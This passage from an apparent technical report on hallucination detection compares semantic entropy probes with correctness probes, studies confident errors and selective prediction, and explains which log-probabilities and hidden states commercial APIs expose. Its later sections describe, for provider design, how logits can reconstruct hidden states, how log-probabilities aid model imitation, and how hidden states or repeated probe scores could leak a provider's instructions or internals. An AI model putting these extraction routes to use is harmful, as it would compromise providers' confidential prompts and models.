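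The case for semantic entropy probes would be strong if they beat both correctness probes and the input-only baselines on the left-out tasks. Correctness probes might do as well when trained on tens of thousands of examples, as Yax and colleagues' results suggest, and the choice would then depend mainly on which labels are easier to collect. If neither kind of probe beat the input-only baselines, there would be little reason to read hidden states for unfamiliar questions, and sampling several answers would be safer.

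## Errors the model repeats with confidence

Even a semantic entropy probe that reproduced its training labels perfectly would miss some errors, because the labels miss them too. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the hottest planet and answers Mercury every time, when the right answer is Venus. All ten answers fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero and the training label is "low". A question the model always gets right, such as which planet is largest, has the same label, so training pushes the probe to give both questions a low score.

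Semantic entropy can be low even if the model doesn't give the same wrong answer every time. If it gives that answer 90% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it in 35% of cases. This rises to 60% of cases if the model gives the answer 95% of the time, and 90% if it gives it 99% of the time. If one of the ten samples differs, the entropy is still only 0.33 nats, which many thresholds would count as low.

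To see what this costs, take 100 questions and a perfect probe:

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 |

The probe flags 18 of the 30 wrong answers and passes 60 of the 70 right ones, for an AUROC of 0.73. A system that answers only the low-entropy questions gives 72 answers, and 12 of them (17%) are wrong. With a perfect probe, no threshold can reduce that share, because all 72 get the same score. A real probe gives graded scores and may happen to rank some of the 12 as riskier, as Phillips and colleagues suggest for the student network in semantic self-distillation. But its training labels don't distinguish those 12 from the 60 right answers.

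### How common confident errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted confident errors in nine open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. They counted an error as confident if the greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of confident errors stayed level or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of their mistakes. Some of the confident errors would have varied at temperature 1.

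Lack of knowledge does not explain all confident errors. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly and found that between 9% and 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that the same confident errors recur across settings, so they are not random noise.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can make its answers more uniform. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each question from two versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the assistant version. The rate was lower for the assistant versions of Llama-3.2-3B (5.5%) and Mistral-7B (1.0%). In one model that Liu followed through its training, most of the change came from direct preference optimization,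 which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Semantic entropy can't rank questions on which every sample agrees. On such questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities still scored 0.603. When a model's answers are very uniform, a semantic entropy probe also has few "high" examples to learn from.

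Tan and colleagues then tested detectors separately on the two kinds of error, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their correctness probes were small neural networks, with separate training for each kind of error. The table averages the AUROC over the four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
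| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The score of 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of a confident error. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the model's sampled answers agreed, so their entropy is close to zero, while some right answers vary and so are scored as riskier. The drop for correctness probes is more informative because, even when trained on labelled confident errors, the probes separated them less well from right answers, though still well above chance.

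The second model helps because models often make different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got confidently wrong. For confident errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on its own hidden states scored 0.825, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. This is good evidence that observer models help, at least on science questions.

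### Entropy and correctness on the same questions

In their study of selective prediction, Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy, semantic entropy probes and correctness probes on four small models. The questions came from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions rewritten to need open answers. Both kinds of probe were linear and read the last token of the prompt (TBG). These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA:

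| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the rank correlation between semantic entropy and the correctness probe's risk score. The two scores are only moderately related; a correlation of 1 would mean they put the questions in the same order. Semantic entropy detects errors clearly better than the correctness probe for Llama and Ministral, but the probe does better for Qwen.

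A large share of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, have zero semantic entropy, so that measure can't separate the confident errors from the correct answers. The correctness probe gives these answers a wide range of scores, often rating the wrong ones as higher risk.

The semantic entropy probe does worse than the correctness probe for all four models on both TriviaQA and MedicalQA, but better for three of the four on BioASQ. Each test used only 150 questions, and the standard deviations are mostly between 0.03 and 0.06, so any single comparison is weak evidence. Over the twelve comparisons as a whole, the correctness probe does better on familiar questions.

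### Declining to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers a question only if the detector's risk score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise declines. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold from its lowest to its highest value traces a risk–coverage curve.

Suppose two detectors rank the same ten questions from safest to riskiest, and the model gets six right (R) and four wrong (W):

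- Detector A: R R R W W R R R W W
- Detector B: W R R R R R R W W W

Both have an AUROC of 0.75, because each puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one in 6 of the 24 possible pairs. Their risk–coverage curves are very different:

| Coverage | Risk with detector A | Risk with detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

If the operator can accept a 20% error rate, detector B is better because it allows seven answers, while detector A allows only three. If the limit is 10%, detector A still allows three answers, but detector B can't allow any because its error rate never falls below 14%. Detector B ranks one confident error as the safest answer, so any threshold that allows some answers also allows that error.

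The area under the risk–coverage curve summarises the curve in one number. Phillips and colleagues subtract the area for a perfect ranking to get the excess area. Averaging the risk over the ten coverage levels gives an excess of 0.11 for detector A and 0.25 for detector B, although their AUROCs are equal.

An operator also needs to choose a threshold before seeing the live questions. Phillips and colleagues choose it on 150 calibration questions, taking the highest threshold that keeps the error rate at or below a target α. They then measure the error rate on the test questions, *R*(α). Target calibration error (TCE) is the average gap between the two for targets from 5% to 30%:

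$$\mathrm{TCE} = \operatorname{mean}_{\alpha}\,\lvert R(\alpha) - \alpha \rvert$$

If targets of 10%, 20% and 30% lead to actual error rates of 18%, 22% and 29%, the gaps are 8, 2 and 1 points, and the TCE is 0.037. An error rate below the target raises the TCE as much as one equally far above it. When a system declines every question, Phillips and colleagues substitute the model's overall error rate, so a high TCE can mean too many errors or no answers. On MedicalQA, where Gemma gets only 17% of questions right, six of the seven methods have the same TCE of 0.657, which is about what a system that never answers would get.

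A score can have a good AUROC and still miss strict error targets, as Ministral's results on BioASQ show. The model gets about half the questions wrong. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.811 and the semantic entropy probe 0.798, both better than the correctness probe's 0.759. But with either entropy score, the system can reduce its error rate to 15% only by declining nearly every question. When Phillips and colleagues tuned the threshold to a strict target, the actual error rate stayed well above it.

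At the strict end of the curve, the error rate is calculated from few answers. If a system answers 20 questions, one more error raises the rate by five percentage points. We would still expect this failure if some of the lowest-entropy answers are confident errors.

### Combining the two scores

Since the correctness probe can separate answers that semantic entropy treats alike, Phillips and colleagues combine them. They fit a logistic regression with two inputs, an entropy score *u*<sub>ent</sub> and the correctness probe's estimate *u*<sub>pc</sub> that the answer is wrong:

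$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(a\,u_{\text{ent}} + b\,u_{\text{pc}} + c)$$

Suppose the fitted values are *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *c* = −2, and two questions have zero entropy. If the correctness probe gives them risks of 0.2 and 0.8, the combined risks are 0.20 and 0.60, so a threshold can now separate them. Replacing the regression with a small neural network did not improve results overall.

These are the AUROCs averaged over the four models:

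| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy and correctness probe | 0.839 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
| Semantic entropy probe and correctness probe | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.662 |

The paper describes the AUROC gains as consistent across all three datasets. That holds for semantic entropy probes, but in the paper's figures, adding a correctness probe to sampled semantic entropy lowers the average AUROC on BioASQ and MedicalQA.

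Combining a semantic entropy probe with a correctness probe helps selective prediction more than the AUROC suggests. Compared with the semantic entropy probe alone, the combination has a smaller excess area in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, and a lower TCE in eight. With Ministral on BioASQ, AUROC falls from 0.798 to 0.774, but TCE improves from 0.100 to 0.069. The combination also has a smaller excess area than the correctness probe alone in 11 of the 12 pairings. The semantic entropy probe therefore seems to add information that the correctness probe didn't learn from its labels, even on familiar questions.

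The worst result comes from adding the correctness probe to sampled semantic entropy for Ministral on MedicalQA. AUROC drops from 0.772 to 0.628, and TCE rises from 0.196 to 0.532. Phillips and colleagues note that the models get few of these questions right, which makes a correctness probe harder to calibrate. Ministral's probe has an AUROC of only 0.569 here.

A well-fitted regression should give such a weak input little weight, so the fitting procedure may be part of the problem. Phillips and colleagues fit the regression on the same 700 questions they used to train the correctness probe. A probe with thousands of weights can be much more accurate on those questions than on new ones, and the regression would then give it too much weight. They acknowledge a mild bias of this kind. Fitting the regression on predictions for held-out questions would avoid it.

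Adding a correctness probe also brings back the need for correctness labels. The combined detector may lose accuracy on unfamiliar questions, as correctness probes often do. Phillips and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same dataset, so their results don't show how large any loss would be.

### Questions chosen for their misconceptions

The misconceptions in TruthfulQA make it a particularly hard test for semantic entropy. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on this dataset, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model was barely less consistent when it was wrong. They report that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, but give no score for these probes.

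The comparison favours the correctness probes. They read ready-made answers, so their high scores may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. Cho and colleagues also drew only five samples, at temperature 0.7, which leaves less variation to measure than ten samples at temperature 1. But more samples may not help much. Liu used ten samples per question and three entailment models of different sizes, and semantic entropy scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on 200 TruthfulQA questions.

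Cho and colleagues say the large gap between asking the model and reading its hidden states is specific to misconceptions. They asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" to rate the answer. On TruthfulQA, this method scored 0.48, while a simple classifier on the hidden states scored 0.93. On three ordinary question sets, the method scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the classifier scored 0.91 to 0.97.

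A correctness probe trained on TruthfulQA also fails to detect errors in general. On the three ordinary sets, such probes averaged between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the models trained as assistants. A probe trained on correctness labels can learn to detect confident errors, but the training questions need to be varied. Otherwise the probe may rely on the model's consistency, as the fine-tuned models of Yax and colleagues did on unfamiliar medical topics, and miss the same errors that a semantic entropy probe misses.

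### Whether the objection is fair

Defenders of semantic entropy can reply that it was never meant to catch these errors, which Farquhar and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues exclude from their definitions. By that standard, a low score on TruthfulQA is not a failure of the method.

The reply is right about the method's purpose, but both papers measure success against all wrong answers, including consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues regard their scores as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a main kind of error, because semantic entropy beat a correctness probe that could in principle detect other kinds too. That argument depends on having a strong correctness probe, and theirs was weak. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the correctness probe did better.

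Correctness probes can also match semantic entropy on the errors it was designed to detect. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a correctness probe trained on a different dataset averaged 0.89 on errors that varied between samples, while sampled semantic entropy averaged 0.88. The probe had learned from errors of that kind, and the two datasets are fairly similar, so this doesn't prove that correctness labels are better in general. But even with confident errors left out, semantic entropy isn't clearly the better training target.

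The reply is also little help to someone who uses the score to decide which answers to release. A selective prediction system releases low-scoring answers, but a low score means only that the model would probably give the same answer again. Before relying on a semantic entropy probe for this, an operator should mark a few hundred low-scoring answers as right or wrong. If 17% of 300 such answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 13% and 21%, and the operator could not safely promise a 5% error rate at that threshold.

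## Why a probe cannot run on a managed API

Most people use the strongest models through a managed API, a service that runs a model on the provider's computers and returns text, sometimes with log-probabilities. A semantic entropy probe needs the model's hidden states, which these services do not return.

### Labels without an input

A user of a closed model can still produce the labels for training a probe. Kossen and colleagues point out that discrete semantic entropy works on black-box models because it needs only sampled answers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference lists a setting that returns up to 128 answers to a single prompt, so one request can supply the ten samples needed for a label. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's service call Claude. That layer returns one answer per request, so the same label takes ten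 requests.

The user may have less control over sampling than Kossen and colleagues had. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Labels for that model would measure how much its answers vary at OpenAI's setting. This is the variation users see, but it may differ from the variation at temperature 1.

After 2,000 questions, the user has 2,000 labels but no hidden states to pair them with, so they cannot fit a logistic regression. Even if the provider trained a probe and published its weights, the user could not run it without the hidden state for each new question. Taking hidden states from an open model instead would make the probe an observer, and it is unknown how well an observer can predict another model's semantic entropy.

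### What a full set of logits reveals

Log-probabilities are the closest thing to a hidden state that these services return, and with enough of them a user could do without the last layer's hidden state. The model computes its logits *z* by multiplying the final hidden state *h* by an output matrix *W*:

$$z = Wh$$

Each row of *W* corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and *h* has 4,096 numbers, so *W* has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Here *h* is the vector after the model's final normalisation, a rescaling step just before multiplication by *W*.

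Since there are many more logits than numbers in *h*, the logits normally determine *h* completely. The exact condition is that *W* has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. In that case a second matrix, *W*⁺, undoes the multiplication:

$$W^{+} = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top, \qquad W^{+} z = h$$

A linear probe with weights *w* on the hidden state then has an exact counterpart with weights *u* on the logits:

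$$w \cdot h = w \cdot (W^{+} z) = u \cdot z, \qquad u = (W^{+})^\top w$$

This does not require knowing *W*, because logistic regression on the logits searches over all values of *u*, and every probe on *h* has a matching *u*.

Suppose that *h* is (3, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in *W* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The logits are 3, 1 and 4. A probe on *h* with weights (0.5, −1) gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. A probe on the logits with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) gives 3 − 0.5 − 2 = 0.5. The two probes agree for every *h*.

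The argument also covers log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a quantity that is the same for all tokens:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In the example that quantity is 4.35, so the log-probabilities are −1.35, −3.35 and −0.35. The weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) sum to zero, so subtracting 4.35 from every input leaves the score at 0.5. In a full-sized model, weights that sum to zero exist for every probe if no weighted sum of the columns of *W* gives all tokens the same value.

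A probe on logits could express the same scores as one on hidden states. However, it would have 32,000 weights instead of 4,096, and the L2 penalty would favour different solutions, so the regularisation constant *C* would need retuning.

Even a complete set of logits gives information about only the last layer. Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes for Phi-3 Mini use hidden states from layers 21 to 25 of 32, and the argument above doesn't show how to recover them.

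A TBG probe reads the last token of the prompt, where the logits predict the first token of the answer. An SLT probe reads the last token of the answer, where the logits predict the end-of-sequence token, which is not part of the text. OpenAI lists log-probabilities for the tokens of the message, so the list appears to leave out the position an SLT probe reads.

### What twenty log-probabilities leave out

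No major provider returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Users get them for at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so the argument fails in two places.

A linear probe multiplies each input by a fixed weight, so each input has to mean the same thing every time. In the full list of logits, the 500th number always belongs to the same token, but the tokens in the top 20 change from query to query. They may include "Paris", "The" and "It" for a question about a capital, and digits for a question about a treaty. The user could make a slot for every token in the vocabulary, but 31,980 of the 32,000 slots would be blank for each question.

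The other way to proceed would be to work out *h* first and then apply a probe to it. Subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the shared quantity and leaves a linear equation in *h*:

$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (W_i - W_j) \cdot h$$

Here *W*ᵢ is the row of *W* for token *i*. Twenty log-probabilities give 19 independent equations of this kind, but Llama-2-7B's hidden state has 4,096 unknowns, so the hidden states that satisfy all 19 equations form a space of 4,077 dimensions. The user also knows the absolute size of the probabilities and that every other token was less probable, which narrows the possibilities but leaves more than one. Unless the probe's weights are a linear combination of the same 19 row differences, hidden states that fit the equations can have very different probe scores.

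That calculation assumes an open model, whose *W* is public. For a closed model, *W* is unknown as well. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies a lukewarm restaurant review. The log-probability is −0.0214 for "Neutral", −4.8219 for "Positive" and −5.6293 for "Negative". The differences of 4.80 and 5.61 are the left-hand sides of two equations, but only Google has the coefficients on the right. Asking more questions doesn't help, because each one adds at most 19 equations and a new hidden state to solve for.

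A semantic entropy probe cannot run on twenty log-probabilities, though they are useful for other measures of uncertainty, such as perplexity or the entropy of the next token.

Managed APIs can also interfere with the standard form of semantic entropy, which needs the probability of each sampled answer. According to OpenAI, a generated token outside the 20 most probable gets the value −9999.0 in place of its log-probability. In a ten-token answer, one such value lowers the average log-probability to about −1,000, and the answer's estimated probability becomes zero. Discrete semantic entropy avoids this problem because it only counts answers.

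### What the providers return

This is what users of the large providers can get:

| Provider and models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Anthropic: Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible layer | None |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 alternatives per token |
| Google: Gemini 3 models | None |

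The OpenAI rows come from *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models. OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that option. The Calibrated Entropy Score of Villani and colleagues needs log-probabilities, so it cannot run on GPT-6 Astra.

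With the other three models, the user has to choose between reasoning and log-probabilities. Someone who turns reasoning off to collect log-probabilities measures the model's uncertainty when it answers immediately, which may be a poor estimate of its uncertainty after several thousand tokens of reasoning.

The complete response documented for OpenAI's chat API contains the message, optional log-probabilities, token counts and some administrative fields. It has no field for hidden states.

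Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores requests for log-probabilities. The layer is mainly for testing. Anthropic directs developers to its native interface for features such as citations and prompt caching, but does not list log-probabilities among them.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. Dong suggested using them to send ambiguous classifications to a human reviewer and to check how well retrieved documents support an answer. Google later withdrew them from newer models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported getting log-probabilities from two Gemini 3 models until the service began to reject the same requests with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found the same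 on both Vertex AI and Google's AI Studio, asked whether it was a bug, and was told that the change was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, but the error message is consistent with it.

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud platform that resells other companies' models, has offered GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 since June 2026 through an interface compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI notes that the supported features vary by region, so a feature that works on OpenAI's own service may be missing on Amazon's.

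A developer should send a test request for each combination of model, platform and interface, and check that the response contains log-probabilities. Checking only for errors would miss cases like Anthropic's layer, which returns a normal answer without them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user tested four GPT-5 models and found that requests specifying only the number of alternatives succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. After the user added a second required setting, three of the four models still failed with a server error when the user requested two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but the same error from GPT-5.4-mini.

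### Why providers limit access

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for these limits. The most obvious reason is competition. A company can imitate a model by training its own model on the original's answers, and this works better if the answers come with probabilities. If a model writes "1848", the text alone gives the imitator one token, while twenty log-probabilities could also show that 1849 was a close second and 1948 a distant third. A hidden state contains even more information. Researchers have also recovered some details of commercial models from the logits or log-probabilities that their services returned.

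Hidden states also raise a confidentiality problem. The hidden state for a token depends on all the tokens before it, which often include instructions that the provider or an app developer puts before the user's question. Someone with enough hidden states might be able to work out part of those instructions.

Providers have another reason to drop log-probabilities for reasoning models, since the numbers can be misleading. Suppose a model reasons its way to 1848 in six runs out of ten and to 1849 in the rest. By the time it writes the final answer, the year is already in its reasoning, so it may give the digits a probability of 0.99 in every run. The log-probabilities of the visible answer would then make the model look nearly certain, even though its answer changes between runs. Requests for log-probabilities from GPT-5 models can return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning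 models", which fits this explanation but does not confirm it.

The same problem would affect probes. A TBG probe uses the hidden state from before the reasoning begins, so it would have to predict the outcome of thousands of reasoning tokens. An SLT probe uses a hidden state from after the model has settled on one answer, and that state may contain little information about the alternatives. Kossen and colleagues tested models that answer directly, so their results do not show how well either probe would work on models that reason first.

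An API could return the hidden states a semantic entropy probe needs without sending much data. At two bytes per number, one hidden state of Llama-3-70B takes 16 kilobytes. Returning all 80 layers for every token of a 500-token answer would take about 655 megabytes, but the probe needs only one token and a few layers. A full set of logits has more numbers than the last-layer hidden state it is computed from, almost eight times as many in Llama-2-7B, and adds no information about that layer.

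### Running open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read its hidden states if the software exposes them. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many researchers use, returns the hidden states of every layer on request. Programs designed to serve many users quickly usually imitate OpenAI's interface by default, returning text and optional log-probabilities. Exporting hidden states from these programs may require a special mode, an extension or a change to the code, so an operator who plans to use a probe should check this before choosing the software.

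One workaround is to let the fast program write the answer, then run the question and answer through a second copy of the model in Transformers. A single forward pass over the whole text produces the hidden state for an SLT probe. A TBG probe needs only the question. However, the second copy takes up additional memory, about 14 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model and 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter one, at two bytes per weight.

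Small mismatches between training and use can spoil a probe's scores without raising an error. For a 32-layer model, Transformers returns 33 sets of vectors, because the first set holds the input embeddings. Someone who forgets this will apply the probe to the layer next to the right one. Transformers may return the final set after the last normalisation step, while another program may export it before that step. If the serving program stores the model's weights at lower precision, the hidden states will differ a little from those in the training data. A simple safeguard is to run about a hundred training questions through the live system and compare the probe's scores with the original ones.

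Open weights do not help someone who only uses the model through another company's service. If the service returns text alone, the model is as closed to its users as GPT-6 Astra. In an older example, Anyscale, a company that hosted open models, allowed at most five alternatives per token, according to its documentation page *Output log probabilities*. It allowed none for the chat version of Llama-2-70B, although Meta had released its weights for download.

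When a managed API serves an open-weight model, users can download the same weights and pass the API's answers through their own copy, which they can't do with a closed model. The hidden states will be close to the originals only if the service runs the same version of the model at similar precision and adds no instructions of its own to the prompt. Users also need hardware that can run the full model, which they would otherwise avoid by using the API.

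### Remote access to activations

Researchers without that hardware can use a service built for studying models' internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open models on shared computers. Users write Python code with a library called NNsight to specify which points in the model they want to read or change. The service runs the code alongside the model and returns the results they requested.

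To train a semantic entropy probe, a researcher could request one hidden state for each of 2,000 training questions. At 8,192 numbers per state, the training set would take up about 33 megabytes, and the researcher could fit the probe on a laptop. To score a new question, they could either download its hidden state or send the probe's weights to the service and get back a single score.

This makes it practical to test probes on models that few universities could run themselves, such as Llama-3.1-405B, which needs about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. But the service can host only models whose weights are public, so it gives no access to the closed models behind commercial APIs. It is also a shared research facility and is not meant to serve a company's customers.

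### Scores that a provider could return

The provider of a closed model already has the hidden states. It could run a probe on its own servers with almost no extra computation and return only the score.

No major provider is known to return a probe's estimate of factual uncertainty, although OpenAI returns other kinds of scores with its answers. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI, developers have been able to request moderation results for both the prompt and the answer in the same response. The company also monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment while it works as an agent, and can send an alert or stop the conversation. These checks cover harmful content and unwanted behaviour, not factual errors.

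The nearest product is OpenAI's Decisions API, a service for questions with a limited set of answers (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). It uses GPT-6 Luna and runs up to ten times faster than the same model on OpenAI's main interface. Developers can ask for a yes-or-no judgement, a choice between options or a score. Willison (*Release*, 2026) asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0.

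A developer could use GPT-6 Luna as a judge of whether another model's answers are true. At ten cents per million input tokens and no charge for output, checking a million claims of 200 tokens each would cost $20. This would not measure how much the other model's answers vary, and GPT-6 Luna could make the same errors as that model.

For yes-or-no questions that GPT-6 Luna answers itself, the returned probability may come closer to semantic entropy. If that probability is the chance that the model would answer "yes", a value of 0.8 gives an entropy of 0.50 nats without any sampling. This would not work for questions such as a person's birthday, where the possible answers are not listed in advance.

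If a provider offered a semantic entropy score, users could test it without access to hidden states by comparing it with the discrete semantic entropy of answers they sampled themselves. A test with 300 questions and ten answers to each would require sampling 3,000 answers.

### What a provider would have to expose

A score from the provider's own probe is the smallest step, but it leaves the provider to choose the training questions. A hospital that wanted a probe trained on medical questions would need more access. These are the main options, from least to most revealing:

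| What the provider returns | What users could do | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A score from the provider's own probe | Flag doubtful answers | One number per answer |
| A score from a probe fitted to the user's labels | Train probes for their own questions | One number per probe and answer |
| A compressed hidden state | Train and test many probes themselves | A few hundred numbers per answer |
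| All the logits for one token | Train probes equivalent to those on the last layer | The last hidden state in another form, and how many numbers it has |
| Raw hidden states | Train probes on any layer the provider includes | The model's internal vectors themselves |

The second option would suit semantic entropy because users can already make the labels from text. They would upload questions labelled high or low, much as companies upload examples to fine-tune a model. The provider would collect the hidden states, fit the weights and keep both. But it would have to limit the number of probes per user, because each score can be converted back into a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. A user with 4,096 probes whose weights were known and independent could solve for all 4,096 numbers. Keeping the fitted weights secret and rounding the scores would make this much harder.

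The provider could compress a hidden state by multiplying it by a secret matrix with, say, 256 rows and returning the 256 results. The algebra is the same as for logits, except that the hidden state's 4,096 values cannot be recovered from 256 numbers. Only some of the probes possible on the full vector can be expressed on the compressed one, and it would take an experiment to measure how much accuracy they lose. The provider could instead return a list of angles to 300 anchor prompts, which Bakker and Louizos used to move probes between models.

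Returning all the logits would be a poor compromise, because it would reveal about as much as the last hidden state, in more data, and still leave out the middle layers. Stacey and colleagues found that correctness probes on the middle layers transferred better to a different task than probes on the last layer.

Every option also depends on the provider keeping the model fixed or announcing each change, because a probe can become unreliable after an update and still return plausible scores. OpenAI's chat API has a system fingerprint field that developers can use to detect changes in the backend configuration, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated. A provider that let users train their own probes would need to offer dated versions of the model, keep the old version running while users collected new labels, and tell them when it would shut the old version down.
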